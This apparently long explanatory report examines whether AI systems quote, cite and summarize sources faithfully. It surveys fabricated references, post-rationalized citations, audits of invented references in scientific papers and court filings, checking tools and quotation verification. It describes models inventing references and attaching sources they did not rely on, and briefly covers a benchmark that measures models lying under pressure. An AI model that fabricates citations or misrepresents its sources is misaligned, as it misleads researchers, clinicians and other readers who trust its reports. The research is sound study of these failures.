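# Faithful quotation, citation and summary as a test of honesty in AI systems

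## What honest quoting, citing and summarizing requires

Attribution means telling a reader which source a statement comes from, by quotation, citation, link or name. Chat assistants link to web pages, and research agents, which search repeatedly and read many pages before writing a report, can attach dozens of citations to one answer. People also ask both kinds of system to summarize documents they don't have time to read. In each case someone can compare the source with what the system wrote, so faithfulness to sources is one of the few parts of honesty in AI that researchers can measure fairly directly.

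### How a system comes to write a citation

A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as answering questions or summarizing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides its training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, usually by predicting each word of a text from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for its intended use. The finished model writes an answer by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Its memory is stored in the weights, which contain no library of documents to look things up in and no reliable record of which page a fact came from.

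A language model's recall works well for facts that appear often in its training text and badly for obscure ones. In May 2025, for their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles from three different universities, and none got the title or the year right. Part of the explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get one right if it has learned that particular fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Titles, dates and page numbers, which make up most of a reference, seem similarly hard to predict. The other part of the explanation is that most tests give a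 point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one cause of fabrication in a Claude model. The model declines to answer by default, but an internal signal for familiar names switches the refusal off. Sometimes the signal fires for a name the model recognizes but has no further information about, and the model then makes up plausible details.

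Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to get around this by fetching passages for the question and placing them in the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator, which was an ordinary language model, then wrote an answer with the question and the passages in front of it. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is roughly

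p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the generator's probability of writing that answer when it has the passage. The generator's weights enter the second factor whatever the passage contains, so memory never drops out. On one standard set of questions the system still answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero. For accuracy this is a bonus. For attribution it is awkward, because a model with passages in front of it may still be answering from memory.

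Current assistants work on the same principle, with web pages or a company's files in place of the Wikipedia passages, and their instructions usually ask for citations. The model predicts the text of a citation just as it predicts the rest of the answer. In the experiments in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), whether a small model cites its document depends on whether it writes an opening bracket or a full stop after the answer.

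A claim is a single checkable statement in an answer, usually a sentence or part of one. A checker is a model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade another model's output. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones.

### Truth, faithfulness and honesty

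A statement can match the world, match its source, or match what the speaker believes. People tend to run these together, and so did some of the early research. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate truth from honesty in logical notation:

- Truthful: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ is_true(S).
- Honest: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S).

Faithfulness can be written the same way, with a source P added: attributes(S, P) ⇒ supports(P, S). This condition doesn't depend on whether S is true or whether the speaker believes it. In ordinary usage, being honest also means not trying to mislead, which the second formula doesn't require. Evans and colleagues count misleading people with true statements as a failure of truthfulness in a broad sense, but leave it out of their narrower definition because it is hard to specify.

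A text can easily have some of these three properties and lack others. A careful summary of a mistaken article is faithful but false. An advocate who accurately quotes the one favorable trial out of ten is truthful and faithful, but still misleads. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that is true but unfaithful. One of the paper's systems summarized a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London and placed the election in 2016, which was the correct year but did not appear in the article.

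People disagree about whether it is an error for a summary to add a detail, such as a year, that the source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues would allow outside knowledge that is true and improves the summary, and they point out that human journalists often add such details. Yet over 90% of the outside material in their systems' summaries was wrong, though those systems are old and the figure is weak evidence about current ones. When a summary attributes the detail to the source, counting it as an error seems right whatever the error rate, because a reader who sees "according to the article" will expect to find the year in the article.

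Faithfulness is easier to test than truth or honesty. Testing truth requires knowing the answer. Evans and colleagues concede that society often does not, so they propose a standard against statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", which requires an agreed way of estimating likelihood. Testing honesty requires access to beliefs, and it is debatable whether language models have any. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement one believes false with the intention that the receiver accept it as true. As a stand-in for a model's belief, they use its answer to neutral questions, provided it stays consistent. Each test item has a prompt that creates pressure to lie, three neutral questions and, for yes-or-no matters, two indirect questions. An LLM judge then converts the replies into comparable answers. On 150 examples, the automated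 and hand labels agreed 86.4% of the time. The procedure tests for outright falsehoods but not for misleading by omission.

Faithfulness is much simpler to test than honesty. The source stays the same whatever the model or the tester believes, and anyone who can read it can repeat the comparison. The comparison alone does not show whether an unfaithful sentence is also dishonest.

Cited sources are not always open to inspection. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download every web page that ten search-equipped models had cited in answer to 11,200 questions, and retrieved 58.3% of the addresses. Many of the failures came from forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. A system can also pass a faithfulness test by never attributing anything, just as, Evans and colleagues note, a system that never states anything is trivially truthful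 and honest. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much the system says and cites.

### The "according to the source" test

What does it take for a statement to match its source? The standard definition comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if it meets four requirements:

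1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, some part P of a body of texts.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. Spelled out in full, that meaning is a declarative statement that can stand alone once the reader knows the date.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where s is the spelled-out statement.

Rashkin and colleagues use a conversation about George Harrison as their running example. A user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The reply alone could be about anyone, but spelled out in context it becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source paragraph gives a birth date in February 1943 and a release date in November 1968, and never mentions an age. A hearer can still affirm that the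 sentence follows from the source, because subtracting the dates gives 25. The test therefore allows some inference, but it is less clear how much. A harder case is a total running time for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, taken from a text that lists three films separately. The addition is easy, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. People differ on such cases, so the study collected five ratings per item and went by the majority.

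Raters were told to mark an output as not fully attributable if any part of it was unsupported, used misleading wording, left out context that mattered, or changed even a slight detail. They did not judge whether the source was right. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to separate measures, and Seo and colleagues likewise score a source's suitability separately from fidelity to it. A medical answer that accurately reports a personal wellness blog scores well on fidelity but badly on suitability.

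### Five conditions

The "according to" test covers only the relation between a statement and a source that the reader already has. For an attribution to be honest, the source has to exist, contain any words in quotation marks, and support the claim. The model also has to have relied on the source, since a citation suggests where the answer came from. A summary also has to keep the source's content and scope.

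Each condition can fail while the others hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's input includes a trial report with this sentence: "In a trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks." (Systolic pressure is the higher number in a blood-pressure reading, and diastolic is the lower.) Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model worked from this report and cites it.

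| Condition | Invented answer that fails it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | "In a trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks, according to a 2023 article in the *Journal of Pressure Medicine*." | There is no such article. The finding matches the report the model had. |
| The quoted words are in it | "According to the report, the drug 'reduced systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks' in 120 adults under 65." | The report has "lowered". The meaning is the same, but the quotation is not exact. |
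| It supports the claim | Asked about diastolic pressure: "According to the report, it fell by 4 mmHg over eight weeks in 120 adults under 65." | The report's figure is for systolic pressure. |
| The model relied on it | "According to the report, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks in a trial of 120 adults under 65." | The model wrote this from memory and then attached the report, which happens to agree. |
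| A summary keeps its content and scope | Asked for a summary: "According to the report, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in adults." | The age limit, the size of the trial and the eight weeks are gone. |

Strictly speaking, a source that does not exist cannot support anything either. The first answer still counts as a single failure because its content is correct when checked against the real report, and only the reference is bad. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) consider invented references relatively easy to spot and associate them especially with models without retrieval.

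The wrong verb in the second answer does no harm here. But quotation marks mean that the words inside them are the source's exact words, and a program can check this by searching the text, without judging meaning. Checking whether a source supports a claim does require judgment, which researchers then condense into scores. An answer can cite a real, relevant source and still drop a qualifier from the finding or reverse its direction. Seo and colleagues built their grading scale to catch these two distortions, among others.

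The fourth answer differs from the others because nothing in its text is wrong. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Their definition therefore requires reliance on the document as well as agreement between the two texts. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital already has "Berlin" in memory. It may then look for a passage to go with that answer, and may find one that names the capital or one about Berlin's nightlife. They call it post-rationalization when a model produces a statement first and then cites a passage the statement did not come from. Van Dort and Heuss similarly distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim.

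Whether the model relied on the report makes no difference to a reader who opens it and finds the sentence there. But many readers will not open it, and in law or medicine many could not easily judge what they found. They take the citation as a sign that the answer came from the document. If the model was writing from memory, the match between its answer and the report was partly luck, and it gives them little reason to trust the next citation.

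The boundary between support and scope is less sharp than the table suggests. Raters following the instructions of Rashkin and colleagues might well reject the last answer for missing context. The two conditions are still worth separating, because a test that only checks whether each claim follows from the source will pass that answer. The drug did lower systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in adults, but a 70-year-old reader would reasonably take "adults" to include people of 70, and the trial had none.

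## Whether the cited source exists

Existence is the easiest of the five conditions to check, because a reader only has to look the source up. Researchers have used software to look up well over a hundred million references. Their estimates of the share that are fabricated references, meaning the cited work does not exist, range from one in 24,000 to one in six, though the researcher who reported the highest figure has since withdrawn it. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team counted.

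### Why invented references look real

A language model learns the rigid format of references almost perfectly. It also learns which surnames, title words and conferences tend to occur together in a field. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes fabricated references as combinations of these pieces, for example the surname Vaswani, the conference NeurIPS and a title made from current jargon. Each piece is likely given the others, but nothing in the process checks whether the cited paper exists.

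Kalai and colleagues, whose argument about birthdays applies here too, derive the problem from a comparison between writing and judging. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

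err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_sort is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero, and |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with titles and page numbers. So a freshly pre-trained model that cannot tell real titles from invented ones will also write invented ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

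Models are more accurate about famous papers than obscure ones, as they are with other facts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which accuracy rose with a work's citation count. Among references to real works, models got the title right most often and the DOI least often. A DOI is a largely arbitrary string of digits and letters that permanently identifies a publication.

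Post-training could in principle teach a model to leave the line blank, but tests are usually scored in a way that rewards guessing. A penalty for errors can remove that incentive when the model is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and a blank earns zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

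Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. They then tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised the score at every error penalty they tried. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every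 time.

SimpleQA doesn't ask for references, so extending the point about guessed facts to invented papers is an inference. It seems fair, because someone who asks for ten references and receives four will probably think the model has done a poor job.

### How often models invent references on request

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. More recently, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model.

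Naser's own experiment covers ten models and 69,557 references. The rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Most of the ten are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, writing from memory, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

The published fabrication rates are probably also too high. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by its closest match in three databases, and counted everything below 80 as fabricated in the main rates. A model with web search then rechecked samples. It judged that 71 of the 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 with lower scores. Naser calls the published rates conservative, but these errors inflate them.

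The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, and they fit the account of guessing fairly well. All ten models invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, which appear more often in training text. When the prompts asked the same questions without requesting references, 3,030 answers contained no formal citation. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, which had the two lowest rates of invention, also listed only about half as many references as the other models. Different models also tend not to invent the same reference. When at least three named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

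Web search greatly reduces citations to nonexistent sources but does not eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models given real search results still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

### Three audits of published papers

Authors can catch invented references before they publish, but three audits from 2026 give very different estimates of how many they miss.

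Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth collection is PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, of which they sampled 10%.

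Their program took the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and a second search with cleaner titles cut it to 1.54%. The last step was a search of Google Scholar. Many of the remaining references are real works with garbled titles or works that no index lists, so Zhao and colleagues do not call any single reference fabricated. They treat the unmatched rate from before chatbots, which was fairly stable through late 2022, as the level of ordinary error and count only the excess.

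By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers the part of PubMed Central that is open to reuse, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), this amounts to 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number under which the PubMed database lists an article. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published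 biomedical papers* (2026), a program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two didn't match, and the mismatch remained after several filters, the program searched for the cited title in four databases. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and early 2026 (the first seven weeks) was worse still, at one in 277. Reports of the letter also give a figure of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for early 2026. This is higher than one in 277, or 36 per 10,000, because it counts references rather than papers, and some papers contain several fabricated ones.

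The third audit is much smaller and began with a mistake. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. A reader asked how that number fitted the paper's own breakdown, and İlter went back to the data. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, published in November, replaces the 17% with 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. It lists four errors in the first version:

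- **Identifiers.** The program that looked for DOIs accepted letters, dots and slashes after the end of a valid one. Text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces, so the program swallowed the words that followed, failed to find the result, and reported an invented identifier.
- **Missing papers.** The extraction step recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 held a third of all the references, and nine of the 13 real fabrications.
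- **Statistics for single papers.** İlter could not reproduce them from the archived data.
- **Dates.** The first version described a period of 16 months and read a flat trend into it. The papers actually span four and a half months.

None of the 939 citations labeled phantoms in the first version turned out to be fabricated. At least 652 were correct references to real works, and 208 had no counterpart in any reference list and were probably scraps of tables and captions. For the second version, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of the PDFs and reviewed by hand the 326 references that the program could not settle.

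### Why the rates differ

Rates per reference and rates per paper are easy to confuse. A paper with 40 references has 40 chances to contain a bad one, so the rate per paper is usually much higher.

| Audit | Papers and period | Fabricated references | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 (estimated excess) | The method does not judge single papers |
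| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39%, or 1 in 256 (estimated excess) | The method does not judge single papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | 0.0042%, or 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 880 overall; 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| İlter | 50 arXiv surveys, September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14%, or 1 in 693 | 4 of 50 |

The two figures for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 65, partly because Topaz and colleagues average over three years that include 2023, when fabrications were rare. CIDRAP gives their rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At roughly 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 20.

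Most of the rest probably comes from the restriction to references with a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no PubMed record, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached another work's identifier to it. Most fabrications are probably among the 28.5 million references that the team left out. (A later review by Badalova and Mayr describes the rule as "a DOI or PubMed ID", which would be a somewhat looser restriction.) The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were correctly flagged, but it did not estimate how many it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

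Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate a lower bound, but this claim is more open to doubt because the excess includes anything that has made titles harder to match since 2022. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 79 were blog posts, model documentation, theses and similar material that the program had mistaken for missing papers. If authors now cite more of this material and some of it gets past the filter, it will look like fabrication. However, Zhao and colleagues find more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier use of language models, with a correlation of 0.44. Ordinary matching errors are unlikely to follow that pattern so closely, so a large part of the excess is probably fabrication.

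For arXiv the two rates differ by only a factor of three, but it is surprising that İlter's is the lower one, because İlter's papers are later and come from computer science, where Zhao and colleagues find markedly higher rates than in most other fields. İlter's stricter checking explains some of the difference. The program first flagged 49 candidates, or 0.54% of the references, and only five of those survived review by hand. The other eight of İlter's 13 fabrications came from references that the program had classed as near matches. Chance may explain as much of the difference as strictness does, since 11 of the 13 fabrications are in two papers, and without those two the rate would be about 0.02%. İlter's margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, treats the references as independent of one another, which they are not.

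A hand-checked count from a larger set of papers also suggests a low rate. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from eight conferences on AI and computer security through a similar program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these and confirmed 739 as invalid. The invalid citations made up 0.03% of all citations and appeared in 1.07% of papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of affected papers rose to 1.61% in 2025, but it had already averaged 0.89% over the previous five years, and people were making serious reference errors before chatbots were available.

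### Conference papers on language technology

The clearest evidence of a sudden rise comes from the researchers who build language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers all 17,842 papers from six conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional and sister events in 2024 and 2025. The study was limited to references that mention arXiv or an ACL venue, because complete lists of those papers exist. A program flagged 4,104 titles without a close match, in 2,950 papers, and the three researchers then checked those papers by hand.

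They confirmed that 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) contained at least one fabricated reference. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. They stopped checking each paper after finding one fabrication, so their data can't be used to calculate the share of references that were fabricated. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that ACL's 2026 main conference checked the final versions of accepted papers before publication and found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them.

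Fabricated references show a similar rise in computing education research, from a smaller base. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches failed to find the work and some detail was demonstrably false, such as a page range that the volume does not have. In papers from the field's main symposium, they found three such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

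### Thin spread or clusters

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1 points. They take this as evidence against the idea that a few bad actors produce most of the fabricated references. İlter found most of the fabrications in two of 50 papers and concludes that they cluster.

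The two findings are more compatible than they sound, because a long survey can contain several fabricated references even when almost all of its references are real. The worst paper İlter found has seven fabricated references out of 336, and the next has four out of 194. Both rates are about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues would have put these papers in the lightly affected group.

The Lancet audit falls in between. Of its 2,810 affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. Those 246 papers, about 9% of the total, must contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabrications. In the most extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. Another 11 papers, all in one surgical journal, share two core authors and contain 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.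 Topaz and colleagues suspect a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to people who need publications. Some bad actors do seem to be involved, but most affected papers look like the work of people who accepted a list of suggestions and didn't check every item.

### References assembled from real parts

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications are what he calls chimeric references. A chimeric reference combines parts of real publications into a publication that does not exist. One of them concerns REPE, a real method for helping software understand spoken requests in several languages:

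| | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle that mentions alignment at the level of representations and predictions |
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Published in | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
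| DOI | One in the right form for the cited venue | A different one |

A specialist would recognize the method's name and have little reason to look further. Programs do little better, because a title check has to allow for the typos and dropped subtitles in real references. İlter's program accepted a title if it was at least 85% similar to a known one and classed anything between 50% and 85% as a partial match. Eight of the 13 fabrications were classed as partial matches, along with 269 other references, nearly all of them to real works.

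Checking identifiers can make a faulty reference look correct. One survey cites Self-Refine, a real and well-known paper by Madaan and colleagues, under the correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that follows the number finds a real paper and may take the reference as confirmed. Comparing authors can catch such errors only after the program has found the right paper. For five of the nine chimeric references, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, and the automatic comparison flagged only two. İlter found the others by reading the entries.

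It is unclear how common this type is. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a study in which Ansari examined 100 fabricated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers and classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as partly corrupted versions of real references. The line between these two categories depends to some extent on how hard one looks for the original.

A chimeric reference is also weak evidence about who wrote it. İlter notes that a careless author, or reference software filled from a bad source, can produce some of the same errors. Two invented co-authors who appear on separate entries in the same survey make human error less likely there, but don't rule it out.

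### What checking tools can do

Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 fabricated or otherwise faulty, for example with a wrong DOI.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
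| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed almost nothing, but it flagged half of the sound references. Nearly a third of the references in this test were faulty, a far larger share than in ordinary papers, where false alarms therefore matter much more. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, wrongly flagging 28% of the sound references. If it performed the same way on İlter's 9,012 references, it would catch about seven of the 13 fabrications and wrongly flag some 2,500 real works. The test covered only three documents, and sound references elsewhere may be easier to match, but nobody should reject a paper solely because such a tool flagged its references.

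False alarms have mostly mundane causes, such as PDF extraction errors, incomplete databases, and services that block automated queries. İlter recommends that tools at least separate "not found" from "not checked", which some currently treat as the same result.

Automated checks look more useful for picking out suspect papers than for judging single references. Only about 5% of the papers in which Sakai and colleagues flagged one suspicious title contained a fabricated reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. An editor could reasonably send a paper with that many back to its authors and ask for copies of the sources.

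### What passes moderation and review

Moderators at arXiv don't systematically check reference lists, but they reject a disproportionate share of submissions with fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimate that 2.2% of their references were fabricated by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. They also estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references in submissions get past moderation. Journal review removes few of those that remain. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3% of those references were still there. A journal's prestige offers limited protection. Rates were lower in the journals with the very highest impact and higher in those with the lowest, with no clear trend in between.

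In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Editors and researchers disagree about what publishers should do. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a fabricated reference because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the missing works and correct the rest, many of which he thinks contain honest mistakes. Mohammad Hosseini,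 who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls the audit "low-hanging fruit" compared with references that exist but are inaccurate or biased. ArXiv is stricter than most journals. It threatens authors who submit unchecked AI output with a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

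Fabricated references become harder to catch after publication, because they enter the databases that people use to check references. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper on attacks against chatbots, which more than one real paper now cites. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. A fabricated reference that enough authors copy will therefore pass their test, and probably the tests of others who rely on the same database.

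Fabricated citations also appear in court filings, usually as cases that no court ever decided. Zhao and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters Institute article that calls AI fabrications "still pervasive" in legal filings, and an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a top law firm blamed AI for errors in a filing. They expect such errors to be more common outside science, in fields without comparable means of checking. This seems doubtful for case citations, since court decisions are well indexed and opposing lawyers have good reason to look them up. Lists of court cases involving fabricated citations cannot settle the question, because they include only the fabrications that someone caught and do not record how many filings had none.

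## Whether the quoted words are in the source

A program can test a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words. Leading models pass this test nearly every time when given the document, but the passages they quote often support only part of the claim they are cited for.

### How a program checks a quotation

The simplest test is exact string matching, which accepts a quotation only if it appears character for character in the source. It rejects many quotations that any reader would accept, for example because a curly apostrophe has replaced a straight one or a PDF breaks the sentence across two lines. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore also allow normalized matches. Their program puts both texts into lower case, makes quotation marks, dashes and spaces uniform, deletes the source's reference numbers and list bullets, and then searches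 again. A quotation with an ellipsis passes if its fragments appear in the source in their original order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two others.

These looser rules make little difference for strong models. Of the 1,065 quotations that Claude Opus 5 produced in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 99.5% matched exactly and the rest matched after normalization. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 45% matched exactly and 69% matched under the looser rules.

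A match shows only that the words are in the source. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "The drug is safe for most adults but is not recommended for patients with kidney disease." The quotation "The drug is ... recommended for patients with kidney disease" passes the test for ellipses, although it reverses the advice. A complete sentence can mislead too, because writers sometimes state a view in one sentence and reject it in the next. Matching also can't show who is speaking. A newspaper interview may quote the guest's critics, and a search will find a critic's sentence even if the answer attributes it to the guest.

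### From a claim to full support

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a clinician could verify an AI answer from its quotations alone. They used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in all: a simple lookup, a case about one patient, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash then chose the relevant sections for each question once, so that all fourteen models in the test read the same text.

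The prompt asked for two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model had to add a marker with the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation from it. Zhang and colleagues then put every answer through four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that state a checkable clinical claim.
2. The claim needs a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
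3. At least one quotation cited for the claim must match the cited section.
4. An LLM judge receives the question, the claim and the matching quotations, and decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim.

The table gives results for eight of the models, as percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found better quotations.

| Model | With a citation | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by it | After the search |
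|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

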